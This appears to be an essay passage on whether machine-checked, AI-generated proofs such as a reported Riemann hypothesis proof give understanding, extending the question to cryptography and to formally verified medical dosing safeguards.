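Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to explain it as well as confirm it. Hardly any of them doubted it, and they had already proved many results that assume it. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford said in a news report reprinted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Terence Tao had explained in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The first impression of Jonathan Keating, also of Oxford, is that the new proof has "completely different ingredients" from an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, but identifying them could take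 months or years.

The earlier proof, by an OpenAI model, came with a 199-page explanation. Alpöge released no such document and later admitted that his code was "full of garbage". In the same news report, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge by comparing him to someone who finds the right volume in a library of all possible books. Calegari's defence is convincing on whether to believe the result, because the kernel has already checked anything a referee might have asked Alpöge about its correctness. It is less convincing for a reader who wants to know why the method works, because Alpöge can't yet explain that.

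Datta reports that one team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half of 1% of the original. That is still long, but specialists can divide it up and study it.

Formalising a proof used to bring understanding as a by-product. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts how Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to clarify and validate a complicated new argument, which they confirmed in 2021. The people who typed in each step had to work out what it did. AI systems now write the Lean code, so a proof can pass Lean's check without anyone learning anything from it.

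### Asking for explanations as well as proofs

According to Hindustan Times, Calegari tells his students that the goal is understanding, not being the first to prove something by pressing a button. A solution to a hard problem used to be good evidence of understanding, because people could hardly solve one without it. With machine-checked AI proofs, a solution is no longer good evidence that anyone understands the problem.

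Unexplained proofs are still useful. A mathematician who knows that a conjecture is true can stop looking for counterexamples and use it in further work. But if journals and universities keep rewarding solutions, researchers will have little reason to spend a year explaining a proof that a computer has already checked.

Mathematicians can ask for an explanation along with the formal proof. When Anthropic (2026) published an earlier, partial result about the zeta function in August, it released a formal version, a paper by Claude, a shorter informal proof and Claude's account of how it had found the result. In its post on Fermat's Last Theorem, the company accepts that a formal proof should not replace an exposition that people can understand, but adds that formal proofs may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with AI's results.

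But an explanation written by an AI system may not help much. Hindustan Times reports that AI's attempts to explain its arguments have frustrated researchers. Koskinen wanted someone to be able to answer for a scientific result, and a written explanation doesn't meet that requirement unless its author can take questions about it.

Departments could also change how they judge researchers. A mathematics summit has suggested changes to review and hiring, some of which departments could make immediately, though its organisers concede in a post on Planet Musings that many of them may place greater burdens on faculty for a while. A hiring committee might, for example, ask a candidate to explain a proof and answer objections to it, much like the medical examiner who fails a trainee for reaching the right diagnosis by a bad argument. This would test the candidate's understanding, though, and a candidate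 who failed might still have submitted a correct theorem.

### Acting on a checked theorem

Understanding is more urgent when people have to act on a theorem. Suppose an AI system finds a new quantum algorithm for a mathematical problem related to a widely used type of encryption, and Lean checks the proof that the algorithm works. Banks and governments would need to know whether their encryption was still safe, which the theorem does not state.

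The theorem might state, for example, that the algorithm runs in "quasi-polynomial" time. The term covers a wide range of rates at which the number of steps can grow with the size *n* of the problem. If *n* is 1,024, trying every combination of 1,024 bits takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. An algorithm that needs *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while one that needs *n* raised to the power (log₂ *n*)² takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Both algorithms are quasi-polynomial, but at this size the slower one is useless to an attacker. To judge the threat, someone would also have to establish whether real systems depend on the problem the algorithm solves, and how large a quantum computer the algorithm would need.

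Cryptographers would not need to recheck the proof, so they could spend their time on what it implied. But their conclusions would be less certain than the theorem. No kernel can check a forecast that an attack will improve, and other cryptographers could dispute the forecast only by giving reasons based on how such attacks develop.

### How much of this carries over to medicine

*With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that software can't certify an unexplained medical answer the way Lean certifies a proof. A claim about Mary's tumour depends on facts about her body, which can't be derived from axioms. Scientists can at least compare many of AlphaFold2's predictions with experiments before relying on them. A doctor can sometimes do the same by ordering a biopsy, but she can't find out whether surgery is better for Mary than hormonal treatment before choosing one.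 Clinical trials give her only an average over many patients.

Programs that follow explicit rules are more promising. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta mentions that engineers use formal verification to confirm that chip designs work, and that researchers in France have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Similarly, a hospital could put a small program between an opaque dosing system and the patient. Developers could prove that this program blocks every dose above a fixed limit for the patient's weight, whatever the opaque system recommends.

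Such a proof would cover only what the program does with the numbers it is given. Suppose the limit for a drug is 15 milligrams per kilogram, and a nurse enters a child's weight as 20 kilograms when it is 20 pounds, or about 9 kilograms. The program will allow 300 milligrams, just as its developers proved it would, although the limit for this child is about 135. The limit itself comes from studies of patients, and doctors can get it wrong too.

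Researchers can also prove some facts about a neural network, for instance that no slight change in brightness would alter its classification of a particular scan. This proof would rule out one kind of error, but the network could still misclassify the scan at every level of brightness.

Even when a medical recommendation reduces to a calculation, someone has to decide what to calculate. A proof assistant could instantly confirm the arithmetic that favoured palliative care for Alice, but it could not settle how much weight to give the fact that she would miss her granddaughter's birth.
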